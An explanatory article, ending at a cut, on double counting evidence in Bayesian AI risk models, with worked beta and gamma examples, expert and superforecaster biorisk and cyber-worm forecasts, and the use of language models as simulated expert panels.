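# Double counting evidence that experts already saw when forming their priors

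## What it means to count evidence twice

Double counting evidence is the statistical error of using the same observations more than once in a calculation, as if they were separate findings. The resulting estimate moves too far in the direction of the evidence and looks more certain than it should. This often happens when an analyst asks experts for a starting probability and then updates it with data the experts had already seen.

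Models of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are prone to double counting. Data on serious harm are scarce, so modelers often take starting probabilities from experts and revise them as evaluation results and incident reports arrive. But the experts worth asking tend to read those results and reports as soon as they come out, so their starting probabilities may already reflect them.

Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before accounting for a given piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field,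 describes a prior as the information available before considering the data at hand. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, who may have already seen those data. The elicited distribution is what the experts state, and it may or may not be a prior with respect to the data later used to update it.

### Six successes in twenty tests

A model of AI misuse might divide a cyberattack into steps and assign each one a probability that an attacker with AI assistance succeeds. Take a single step, such as gaining administrator rights on a machine that the attacker has already entered, and call its success probability p. (The figures here are illustrative.)

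An expert puts p at around 10%, without much confidence. The analyst writes this down as Beta(1,9). The beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1, and its two parameters behave roughly like counts, in this case one success and nine failures. The mean is 1/10. The sum of the parameters, 10, is the equivalent sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much weight as the prior.

Then an evaluation team tries the step 20 times and succeeds six times. The likelihood is proportional to p⁶(1−p)¹⁴, and multiplying a beta prior by it adds the new counts to the old ones. The posterior is Beta(7,23), with a mean of 23.3% and a standard deviation of 0.076. Because the update is this simple, beta priors are standard for pass-or-fail tests in reliability engineering. The *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* illustrates the method with failure data from nuclear reactor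 components.

Now suppose that the expert had read the evaluation report before the interview. She started from the same Beta(1,9), took the 20 tests into account, and stated her updated belief, Beta(7,23). The analyst treats her answer as a prior and updates it with the same report. He gets Beta(13,37), with a mean of 26.0% and a standard deviation of 0.061. This distribution carries the weight of 50 observations, of which 10 represent the expert's original belief, 20 are the actual tests, and 20 are the same tests counted again.

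The error in the mean is only 2.7 percentage points. The posterior mean always lies between the prior mean (10%) and the observed frequency (30%), depending on the weight of each. If the prior has an equivalent sample size of m and there are n tests, a second copy of the tests moves the mean by a further mn/[(m+n)(m+2n)] of the gap between them. With m = 10 and n = 20, that fraction is 13%. It can never exceed about 17%, which it reaches when the tests carry roughly 0.7 times the weight of the prior. With very few tests, a second copy hardly moves the mean, and with very many, the first copy has already brought it close to 30%. Somebody who checks only the mean may therefore notice nothing wrong. The error in the spread, however, keeps getting worse as the data accumulate.

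The two errors can even work in opposite directions. Counting the tests twice instead of once raises the central estimate of p but lowers the probability that p exceeds 40% from 2.3% to 1.7%. This is awkward for a risk model, because a decision-maker may care most about the upper tail.

### Three quiet years

Evidence can also be reassuring. Suppose the prior for the yearly rate of some serious type of incident is Gamma(1, 2 years). The gamma distribution plays the same role for rates as the beta distribution does for proportions. This prior is equivalent to one incident in two years of observation, so its mean is 0.5 incidents a year. Three years then pass without an incident. The update adds three years to the observation time and nothing to the incident count, giving Gamma(1, 5 years), with a mean of 0.20 incidents a year.

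If the expert's stated belief already reflected those three quiet years, the analyst's update counts them twice. The result is Gamma(1, 8 years), with a mean of 0.125 incidents a year. The probability of at least one incident in the coming year drops from one in six to one in nine, and the analyst's 95th percentile for the rate drops from 0.60 to 0.37 incidents a year.

Double counting thus makes the mean risk estimate too low when the evidence is reassuring and too high when it is alarming. The two cases differ because, after years without an event, the lower mean and the narrower spread both reduce the probability of a high rate, so nothing offsets the error. The mean still shifts by at most 17% of the gap, but that shift can be large relative to the remaining risk. The longer the record without events, the closer the double-counted rate comes to half the correct one. Underestimation is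 probably the more worrying error for the catastrophic outcomes in AI risk models, because the record consists mainly of years in which nothing of the kind happened.

### Partial overlap and the general form

Experts rarely know all of the evidence or none of it. Let the overlap share, w, be the fraction of the evidence's weight already contained in the elicited distribution, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The elicited distribution is then proportional to

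prior × likelihood^w

and a full update with the same evidence produces

prior × likelihood^(1+w).

The correct exponent is 1. Both examples follow from the formula, along with the cases in between.

| Overlap share w | Attack step | Mean of p | Standard deviation of p | Mean incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(7,23) | 23.3% | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | Beta(10,30) | 25.0% | 0.068 | 0.154 |
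| 1 | Beta(13,37) | 26.0% | 0.061 | 0.125 |

A single exponent is a simplification. It is exact if the ten tests that the expert had heard about were a representative half, with three successes. But news of a successful attack probably spreads further than news of a failed one. If those ten tests included all six successes, the analyst ends up with Beta(13,27), whose mean of 32.5% is higher than the 30% that the evaluation team observed. Selective knowledge can therefore push the estimate past the observed rate, which the exponent formula alone would never do.

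With a large body of data, the prior has little effect, and under the usual regularity conditions the likelihood is close to a normal curve around the best-fitting value, proportional to exp(−I·d²/2), where d is the distance from that value and I measures the information in the data. The variance of this curve is 1/I. Full overlap (w = 1) squares the likelihood, which changes the exponent to −2I·d²/2 and the variance to 1/(2I). The standard deviation, and with it the width of the intervals, is then too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

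A 95% interval should extend 1.96 standard deviations to either side of its centre. Double counting reduces this to 1.96/√2, or 1.39, correct standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the interval then contains the true value about 83% of the time, so it misses about one time in six instead of one in 20. With w = 0.5, the coverage is about 89%. In the attack-step example, the interval narrows by a factor of 1.24 (0.061 against 0.076) rather than √2, because the expert's original belief still has some weight and the analyst counts it only once.

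Some statisticians duplicate data on purpose. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (Campbell and Lele, 2013) uses a technique that treats the data as if K people had independently repeated an experiment and all happened to get identical observations. The posterior is then proportional to prior × likelihood^K. For large K, the copies outweigh the prior, and the posterior is approximately normal, centered on the value that fits the data best, with a variance K times too small. The analyst then multiplies the variance by K to get a valid standard error. Somebody who double counts evidence by accident doesn't make this correction.

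Campbell and Lele also use an exception. When the data cannot separate two parameters, the variance does not shrink to zero, however many copies of the data the analyst adds. Suppose the evaluation team recorded only whether a two-step attack succeeded as a whole. Counting the tests repeatedly would make the estimate for the whole attack look far too precise, but the division between the steps would still depend on the prior. In a model with many parameters, double counting can therefore make some outputs falsely precise but not others.

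### Why a coherent Bayesian stays put

An analyst who multiplies by the same likelihood twice is misapplying Bayes' rule. *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* (Holcblat and Grønneberg, 2018) considers an econometrician who applies the rule a second time to the same data. The second application requires the probability of the data given the parameter and everything the econometrician knows, which now includes the data. That probability is one for every value of the parameter, so the second posterior equals the first.

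In the attack example, the expert who has read the report is certain that it records six successes in 20 tests, whatever the value of p, so reading it again gives her no reason to change her beliefs about p. The expression p⁶(1−p)¹⁴ is the right likelihood for somebody who has not seen the results. The analyst mistakenly combines it with the beliefs of somebody who has, and the resulting distribution doesn't describe anyone's state of knowledge. If the expert knew the results of only some of the tests, the consistent likelihood is the probability of the full results given both p and the results she knew.

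This is easy to write down but often hard to do. Holcblat and Grønneberg point out that, in fields without experiments, a researcher's earlier knowledge of the data includes historical events they lived through as well as computed statistics. They doubt that an American econometrician studying the American economy could ever list it all. The same goes for an AI security specialist who has spent years around incident reports and other people's test results. Holcblat and Grønneberg also quote the statistician James Berger, who conceded that, as a matter of strict logic, the complaint that practical priors depend on the data "cannot be refuted". Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence, which matters for whether experts can set aside what they already know.

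### Several experts, one report

Risk models usually draw on more than one expert, and the analyst has to pool their distributions into one. If all of them have read the same evaluation report, the pooling rule determines how many times the pooled distribution counts that report.

Suppose that K experts started from different priors and each took the same likelihood into account. Each elicited distribution is then proportional to that expert's prior times the common likelihood. An ordinary average of these distributions contains one copy of the likelihood, however many experts there are, because the likelihood factors out of the sum. A geometric average, which multiplies the distributions after raising each to a fractional power, also contains one copy, because the powers add up to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use this to show that geometric pooling gives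 the same answer whether the experts learn a common piece of evidence before the pooling or the group learns it afterwards.

Plain multiplication leaves K copies of the likelihood for the shared evidence. Dietrich and List defend it for a different situation, in which each expert has private evidence beyond some fixed background. The K likelihoods then represent K separate bodies of evidence, and the pool should include them all. If every member of a climate panel assigns a probability of 0.9, the panel should go above 0.9 when their grounds are separate but stay at 0.9 when they all have the same grounds.

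The analyst has not yet run his own update in any of these cases. If five experts all start from Beta(1,9) and read the report on the 20 tests, they all state Beta(7,23). An ordinary or geometric average returns Beta(7,23), which is the correct posterior, and the formal update then turns it into Beta(13,37), as with a single expert. Multiplying the five distributions and dividing out four of the five copies of their starting prior gives Beta(31,79), which the update turns into Beta(37,93). This final distribution has a mean of 28.5% and a standard deviation of 0.039, about half of what the standard deviation should be. It has the weight of 130 observations, 120 of which come from counting the 20 tests six times. Averaging therefore keeps a large panel from adding more copies of the evidence, but it doesn't remove the extra copy that the update adds.

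Real panels fall somewhere in between, with some evidence shared and some private. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, model this with two experts who forecast whether a borrower will default. Everyone starts at 50%, and each expert sees the outcomes of two past loans. Suppose each then reports 75%, which in their model means that both loans the expert saw defaulted. If the experts saw four different loans between them, the right combined forecast is 83%. If they had one loan in common, it is 80%. If they saw the same two loans, it follows that the combined forecast should stay at 75%.

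The average of the two reports is 75% in every case, so averaging is right only when all the evidence is common. When the experts have private evidence, the average is not extreme enough. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe this, too, as double counting, because each forecast includes the starting belief and the combined forecast should include it only once. Their result challenges the popular practice of pushing a panel's average towards 0 or 1 because a group knows more than any one member. The more the experts have read in common, the weaker that reason becomes, and sometimes the right forecast is less extreme than the average.

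Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, reaches a similar conclusion with jars of marbles and offers a rule of thumb. Two experts each give a claim a probability of 0.7, and the listener gave it 0.5 before hearing from them. The combined probability is about 0.84 if the experts' evidence is independent and 0.7 if it is identical. For partial overlap, Weatherson suggests guessing what proportion of the evidence is independent and weighting the two answers accordingly, so a guess of half gives about 0.77. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, had already derived a more complex solution for any pattern of overlap. All such methods require someone to know the pattern. Weatherson observes that part of being an outsider is lacking the training that experts share, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the experts have in common.

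### Harmless reuse and related evidence

Using the same data twice can be harmless. Evans (2007), in a *Comment* on methods for checking statistical models, complains that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely and without a precise definition. He notes that some apply it to computing a posterior and then finding its most probable value, which technically uses the data twice but does no harm. In model checking, double use is harmful when someone fits a model to some aspect of the data and then tests the model against that same aspect.

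Evans keeps the uses apart by splitting the information in the data into components and using each for a different purpose. In the attack example, if p really is constant from test to test, the total of six successes in 20 contains all the information the tests provide about p. The order of the successes adds nothing about p, so an analyst can use it to decide on the structure of the model. If all six came in the last six tests, perhaps because the team was learning, a constant p is a poor description and the model needs a success rate that rises with practice. If they are scattered, he can keep the simple model and estimate p from the total, whose information he has not yet used. Evans also allows a check on whether the data conflict with the prior. Under Beta(1,9), the chance of six or more successes in 20 tests is about 8%, which is a little surprising but not enough to reject the prior.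 The evidence is counted twice when the total has already shaped the prior that it is then used to update. An analyst who tries several structures and keeps the one whose estimate of p he likes best makes the same mistake, because he has let the total choose the model.

Evidence that is merely correlated raises a different problem, because related findings are still separate and each may add something. Some authors also call this double counting. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on computing trust from chains of recommendations, uses the term for any combination of opinions that do not come from independent evidence. The effects are similar to those of counting the same evidence twice. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) describes a diagnostic system for lymph-node disease that treated related findings as independent, overcounted their support,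 and produced distributions that were too sharply peaked.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) starts from a formula for how many independent reports a set of correlated reports is worth. If the reports' errors are normal with equal variances, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then k reports are worth k/[1+(k−1)ρ] independent ones. Two evaluations with a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same team ran both on similar models, are worth 1.33 independent evaluations. At a correlation of 1 they are worth one, as when the expert and the analyst read the same report.

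Counting related evidence only once can therefore cause errors too. Shao and colleagues built small artificial problems where each of two sources issues three reports, every report is right 65% of the time, and the exact posterior is computable. When a source's three reports agreed, they were together worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports were copies. They then told several language models to count each source once. Where the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, which increased the mean squared distance between their answers and the exact posterior by 0.044. An analyst who discards a second evaluation because the experts had read the first one likewise undercounts the evidence.

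## Biological risk forecasts made before the test results

Experts cannot take a test result into account before anybody has run the test, and conditional forecasts make use of this. A conditional forecast is a probability that an expert states in advance and that applies if a specified result occurs. When the result arrives, the analyst looks up the expert's forecast for that case.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, applies this method to the risk that large language models (LLMs) could help someone cause an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments to estimate the annual probability, for 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then gave new estimates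 for thirteen hypothetical levels of AI capability.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026. The test covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected models to match virologists only after 2030. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers responded to the forecasts by working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare models with virologists, and found that models had already reached that level. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists as of April 2025. Because the comparison came after the survey, neither the 0.3% nor the 1.5% can include its result. The participants did know about earlier models and tests, and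 their answers presumably reflect them. This causes no double counting as long as the analyst leaves those earlier results out of his own update.

### Reading off the answer

An analyst updating the 0.3% by Bayes' rule would have to estimate how much more probable the test result is if an epidemic is coming than if it isn't. He can skip this step with a conditional forecast, because the expert's 1.5% is a posterior that already accounts for the result, even though she gave it before the result was known.

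Suppose that an expert sees a 30% chance of the result and puts the risk at 1.5% with it and 0.3% without it. (The 30% is illustrative.) Her overall risk before the test is then

0.30 × 1.5% + 0.70 × 0.3% = 0.66%.

If the result arrives, the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises from 0.66% to 1.5%. The analyst should record 1.5% without adjusting it further, because it already reflects the strength of the evidence. By the forecaster's own estimates, the result has a probability of about 68% if an epidemic is coming and about 30% if it isn't. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which is how much the result multiplies the odds of an epidemic.

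If the analyst mistakes the 1.5% for a prior and multiplies its odds by 2.3, he gets about 3.4%, more than twice the correct figure. If the model had failed the test, the expert's answer would have been 0.3%, and a second count would have lowered it to about 0.14%. Each further count multiplies the probability by roughly the same factor again, because a single rare event has no observed frequency for the estimate to converge to. The 17% limit on the shift in the attack-step example therefore doesn't apply.

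The institute's 0.3% is an overall risk, like the 0.66% in the example, not the risk without the result, so it can be used to check whether a set of answers is consistent. An expert who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the result at 1.5% can give the result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That fits a panel that mostly expected the result after 2030, although medians can come from different people and need not obey this limit exactly. Counting a result twice causes a larger error when the result surprised the experts more. With these numbers the Bayes factor is about 5, and a second count raises the risk from 1.5% to about 7.2%.

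The Forecasting Research Institute thought it likely that AI had also reached a second of the thirteen capability levels, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. A model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the other, so the second result should get a smaller factor. If this capability, too, raised the risk to 1.5% on its own, applying a factor of 5 for each result would again give 7.2%, which is too high.

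The remedy is to ask experts about the combination, as the institute did for safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies took measures against users who try to get around a model's restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An analyst can use the 0.4% directly, without guessing how the capability and the safeguards interact.

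### Forecasts for imagined studies

A forecast can also be conditional on the results of a study that nobody has carried out. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. In his main scenario, a randomized trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesize viruses as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If both happen and nobody adds further safeguards, he estimates that the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

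Righetti calculates the final 1.0% risk with a six-parameter model. In the scenario, the number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold, because he assumes that most of the additional people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists are. If the trial produced the specified result, an analyst could either put the new values into the model or use the final 1.0%. An analyst who put in the new values and then multiplied the output by seven would count the trial twice.

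Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which he acknowledges gave them more information but anchored them to his views. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had seen no such estimates. The institute had recommended the superforecasters to Righetti because they gave high-quality answers in that study. Anyone who pools the two sets of forecasts should therefore not treat them as separate evidence.

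Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used the same design for malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They asked respondents to assume that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months, meaning one that spreads without user action, gives the attacker extensive remote control of a machine, and works against widely used software. Given that result, the median expert put the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline. These figures are rough because each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe Righetti and Halstead's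 work as estimates for hypothetical results, and link benchmark scores to the steps of their own cyber models in a similar way.

The last column of the table below shows the result if an analyst raises the odds of the conditional forecast by the same factor a second time.

| Forecast | Baseline | If the specified result occurs | After a second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
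| Epidemic from a lone attacker, author | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Epidemic from a lone attacker, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| $10 billion worm attack, median expert | 12% | 41% | 78% |
| $10 billion worm attack, median superforecaster | 5% | 15% | 37% |

A reader may well question a 78% chance of such a worm within a year. The epidemic figures are less likely to attract attention, because a 7% annual risk doesn't look absurd to someone who has no sense of whether 1% or 10% is normal.

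### When the evidence doesn't match the question

An analyst can take an answer directly from an earlier forecast only if the forecasters were asked about the evidence that later arrived. Halstead and Righetti ran their survey between July 2025 and January 2026, when models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. This result is clearly relevant, but the respondents had imagined a different study, one that measured what hackers can do with AI. Halstead and Righetti think their condition remains unmet because Anthropic has not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that an openly available model at the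 level of Mythos would meet it.

The conditional forecasts are still useful in such a case. The analyst can ask how probable the specified result has become in light of the new evidence and weight the two answers accordingly. Suppose that, in the example with the virology test, some unexpected finding raises the chance of the specified result from 30% to 60%. The overall risk becomes

0.60 × 1.5% + 0.40 × 0.3% = 1.02%.

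Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning. It assumes that the finding affects the risk only by changing the probability of the specified result. If the analyst gets the 60% from experts who already know about the finding, raising that figure in response to it would count the finding twice.

Even a result that somebody specified in advance can arrive at an unexpected time. The virology question concerned the first quarter of 2026, but o3 had reached the threshold by April 2025. The early date is a sign of fast progress, which the 1.5% may not fully reflect. An analyst could reasonably go a little higher, but only because of the timing, since the 1.5% already accounts for AI reaching the threshold.

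The opposite problem arises when the condition in a question is already met when the question is asked. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models rapidly reach the top of public benchmarks for biological risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. All 13 models in the comparison scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. A question about the risk "if a model beats the experts on this test" would describe something that has already happened.

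The risk of double counting depends on the expert's knowledge date, the date up to which she could have known the evidence. If she is certain that the forecast's condition has been met, her overall and conditional risk estimates are equal, and the Bayes factor is 1. If she hasn't heard that it has been met, her conditional forecast is unaffected. The analyst double counts the evidence if he wrongly assumes that she hasn't heard, takes her overall estimate as a prior, and raises it by a factor from an older survey, because she has already raised it herself. He can avoid this by asking each expert how probable she thinks it is that the condition has already been met.

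### Whether people revise as they said they would

Using an expert's conditional forecast as their updated belief assumes that they would hold that belief after seeing the result. A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026 provides some evidence on whether experts do. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt several laboratory tasks, three of them central to reconstructing a virus. Some participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use LLMs.

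Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the forecasts that accompanied the trial. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was running. Before the results were in, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted the outcome. They also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again.

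The median forecaster expected 12% of the trial's internet-only group and 27% of its LLM group to complete all three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

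Because of this order, an analyst knows which number already reflects the trial. The 0.3% is a prior with respect to the trial, and the 0.2% is a posterior. If he had only the second survey and lowered its median by another third because of the trial, he would count the trial twice and get 0.13%.

He could make the same mistake with results that the main forecast didn't cover. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* quotes an analysis devised after the trial, which estimates that LLMs gave a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The essay also mentions that the LLM group finished growing cells about six days sooner. These findings add detail to the low completion rates, but they come from the same 153 people, and the forecasters in the second survey may already have allowed for these findings.

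Parry and colleagues also asked what the outbreak risk would be if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded compared with 5% of those using the internet alone, and 1.3% if half succeeded. In the real trial, about 5% of the LLM group succeeded, and the median risk estimate afterwards was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% stated for that success rate.

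This is only weak support. The question concerned newer models, and Parry and colleagues do not specify whether these answers came from the first or the second survey. In the second survey, the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, which may have influenced them as much as the trial did. The medians also don't show how individuals responded. The 30 people who changed nothing may have thought all along that such a trial is weak evidence about outbreaks, or they may have said they would revise their estimates and then not done so. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each person's earlier answer for a result of about 5% with their later estimate.

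A comparison between the two panels is less encouraging. In the first study, the median expert put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if models matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. o3 had matched them several months before the institute questioned the second panel. Yet before learning the trial's results, the second panel gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, and three quarters of its members gave 1% or less. The second panel's definition of an outbreak was, if anything, slightly broader, which should have raised its estimate.

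The panels had different members, some of whom may not have heard about o3's result or may have trusted AI companies to add safeguards. But the simplest reading is that the actual result impressed people less than the hypothetical one had. An analyst working in late 2025 would then have had to choose between 1.5% and 0.3%. He could not safely multiply the second panel's 0.3% by five to account for the virology test, because if the panel knew about the test and thought little of it, 0.3% was already its posterior.

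People can also react too weakly to hypothetical evidence. van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, gave psychologists descriptions of four experiments on the same theory. The psychologists believed more strongly in the theory the more of the results were statistically significant. Even so, many of them underestimated the evidence when one or more of the results were significant. (The original abstract had "overestimate", which van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, put right.)

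If experts on biological risk underreact to possible test results in their conditional forecasts, an analyst may want to move those forecasts further from the prior. This requires separate evidence of how much the experts underreact, because applying the Bayes factor a second time would give the right correction only by luck. Raising the matter with the experts before the result arrives is safer, because they can still reconsider their forecasts without knowing which one the analyst will use.

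## Language models used as the experts

A set of risk models can require thousands of estimates, and few people know enough about both AI and the risk in question to supply them. Some modelers therefore ask a language model instead. This makes elicitation less expensive and easier to repeat, but it becomes harder to trace which evidence the prior already reflects. An analyst can ask a human expert which reports she has read, but a language model cannot reliably list what it was trained on, because its answer would be generated text rather than a record of its sources.

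The overlap may well be large. The data that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists for updating risk models include benchmarks, incidents and red-team exercises, in which specialists try to make a system behave harmfully. People publish and discuss much of this material online, so it can end up in the next model's training text.

Written rationales are of limited help in identifying which incidents influenced an estimate. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had language models play the members of expert panels and explain each estimate. The explanations showed that the simulated experts had misread a question about ransom payments. But when Lorenz and Fritz sorted the rationales of human and simulated panels into 11 patterns of reasoning, the patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the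 task already explained. An incident may have influenced an estimate even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

The best available knowledge date for a model is its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Companies often publish this date, whereas human experts have no such date. Evidence from after the cutoff has an overlap share of 0, but the share for earlier evidence could be anything from 0 to 1.

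The same evidence can also be counted more times than it would be with a human panel. Suppose a model's training text included the report on the 20 attack tests, the analyst puts the report into the prompt as background, and he then updates the model's answer with it. If the model treats the report in the prompt as new evidence, the report is counted three times, and the original Beta(1,9) becomes Beta(19,51). The mean is then 27.1% and the standard deviation 0.053, whereas counting the report once would give 23.3% and 0.076.

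### SaferAI's simulated panel

SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk, has tried simulated experts on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues rely mainly on human experts, whom they show past incidents, but a single risk model can take those experts up to a month of part-time work. For the simulated version, they had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write profiles of cybersecurity specialists and used five of them. One profile describes a "red team operator" who has led simulated attacks on large companies and cares about what works in practice.

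The language model first identifies what skills an AI system would need to solve a benchmark task and how such a system would help an attacker. It then estimates the attacker's probability of success, checks the estimate for over- or underconfidence, and compares it with real-world expectations. The analysts repeat this for each expert profile and take the simple average of the estimates. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran five profiles on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had one human expert look for implausible values. That review would probably miss double counting, because an estimate that already reflects well-known incidents will look plausible to someone who knows them.

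SaferAI asks for the probability of success conditional on a given task being the hardest that an AI system can solve, so it does no harm if the benchmark score was already in the language model's training data. But the model's estimate of how often attacks succeed is based partly on texts about past attacks, so an analyst who later updates the estimate with those attacks counts them twice.

Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025) validated the simulated panel with four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarize. The panel did well on all four, but the tests provide little evidence about contamination, which is the presence of the relevant data in the training text.

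In one test, the language model predicted from task descriptions how long the fastest human team had needed for problems in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks. The predictions tracked difficulty, but Cybench came out in 2024, and a model with a later training cutoff could have recalled the times. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on competitions from before and after its cutoff, since a sudden drop at that date would suggest recall.

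Two further tests checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction. An attacker's chances should rise with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI can solve, and they should depend sensibly on the attacker's skill and the target's defenses. A contaminated model can pass both tests, because if the incident reports it had absorbed raised every estimate by ten percentage points, the order of the estimates would stay the same.

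The remaining test compared the simulated panel with two groups of human experts, and the panel came close to one group. But the humans had probably read many of the same incident reports as the model, so overlap could be the reason for the agreement. Murray and colleagues also found that estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could be consistent with any overlap share.

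Lorenz and Fritz paid closer attention to dates. They asked simulated panels to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' scores. Their two main models were GPT-5.1 (September 2024 cutoff) and Claude Opus 4.1 (January 2025 cutoff). An early version of Cybench came out before both cutoffs, while BountyBench and CyberGym came out after them. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.97 to 0.98 on Cybench and 0.91 to 0.97 on the newer benchmarks, so recall of published scores can't explain most of the accuracy. Recall might explain part of the small gap between Cybench and the newer benchmarks, but so might other differences between them.

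They also compared the simulated panels with human panels from a study that came out after both cutoffs. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, whereas the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Given the dates, GPT-5.1 can't have copied the humans' answers, but both may have drawn on the same earlier incidents.

### Five profiles, one body of evidence

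A profile changes the perspective from which a language model answers, but all profiles on one model share the same training text. On Barrett and colleagues' questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Agreement among five profiles on one model is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

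SaferAI's simple average is a sensible choice here because, unlike multiplying the distributions, it doesn't add copies of the shared evidence. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) measured how similar the errors in models' answers are. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors on regression coefficients, which describe how strongly each feature, such as a home's size, is related to an outcome, such as its price. The errors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated answers, 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrased prompts, and 0.89 to 0.99 between the two companies' models.

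Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. By the formula for correlated reports, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent answers. An analyst who multiplies the 20 distributions as if they were independent gets intervals more than four times too narrow.

Such high correlations don't prove that the models had absorbed the same data. Zou and Liu attribute much of the common error to the models misunderstanding the question and giving the effect of each feature on its own rather than its effect with the other features held fixed. The correlations were also between 0.96 and 0.99 in a test with randomly generated true coefficients, which no training text could have contained. The cause makes little difference for pooling, because answers with the same errors are not separate evidence.

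### Remembered records and remembered relationships

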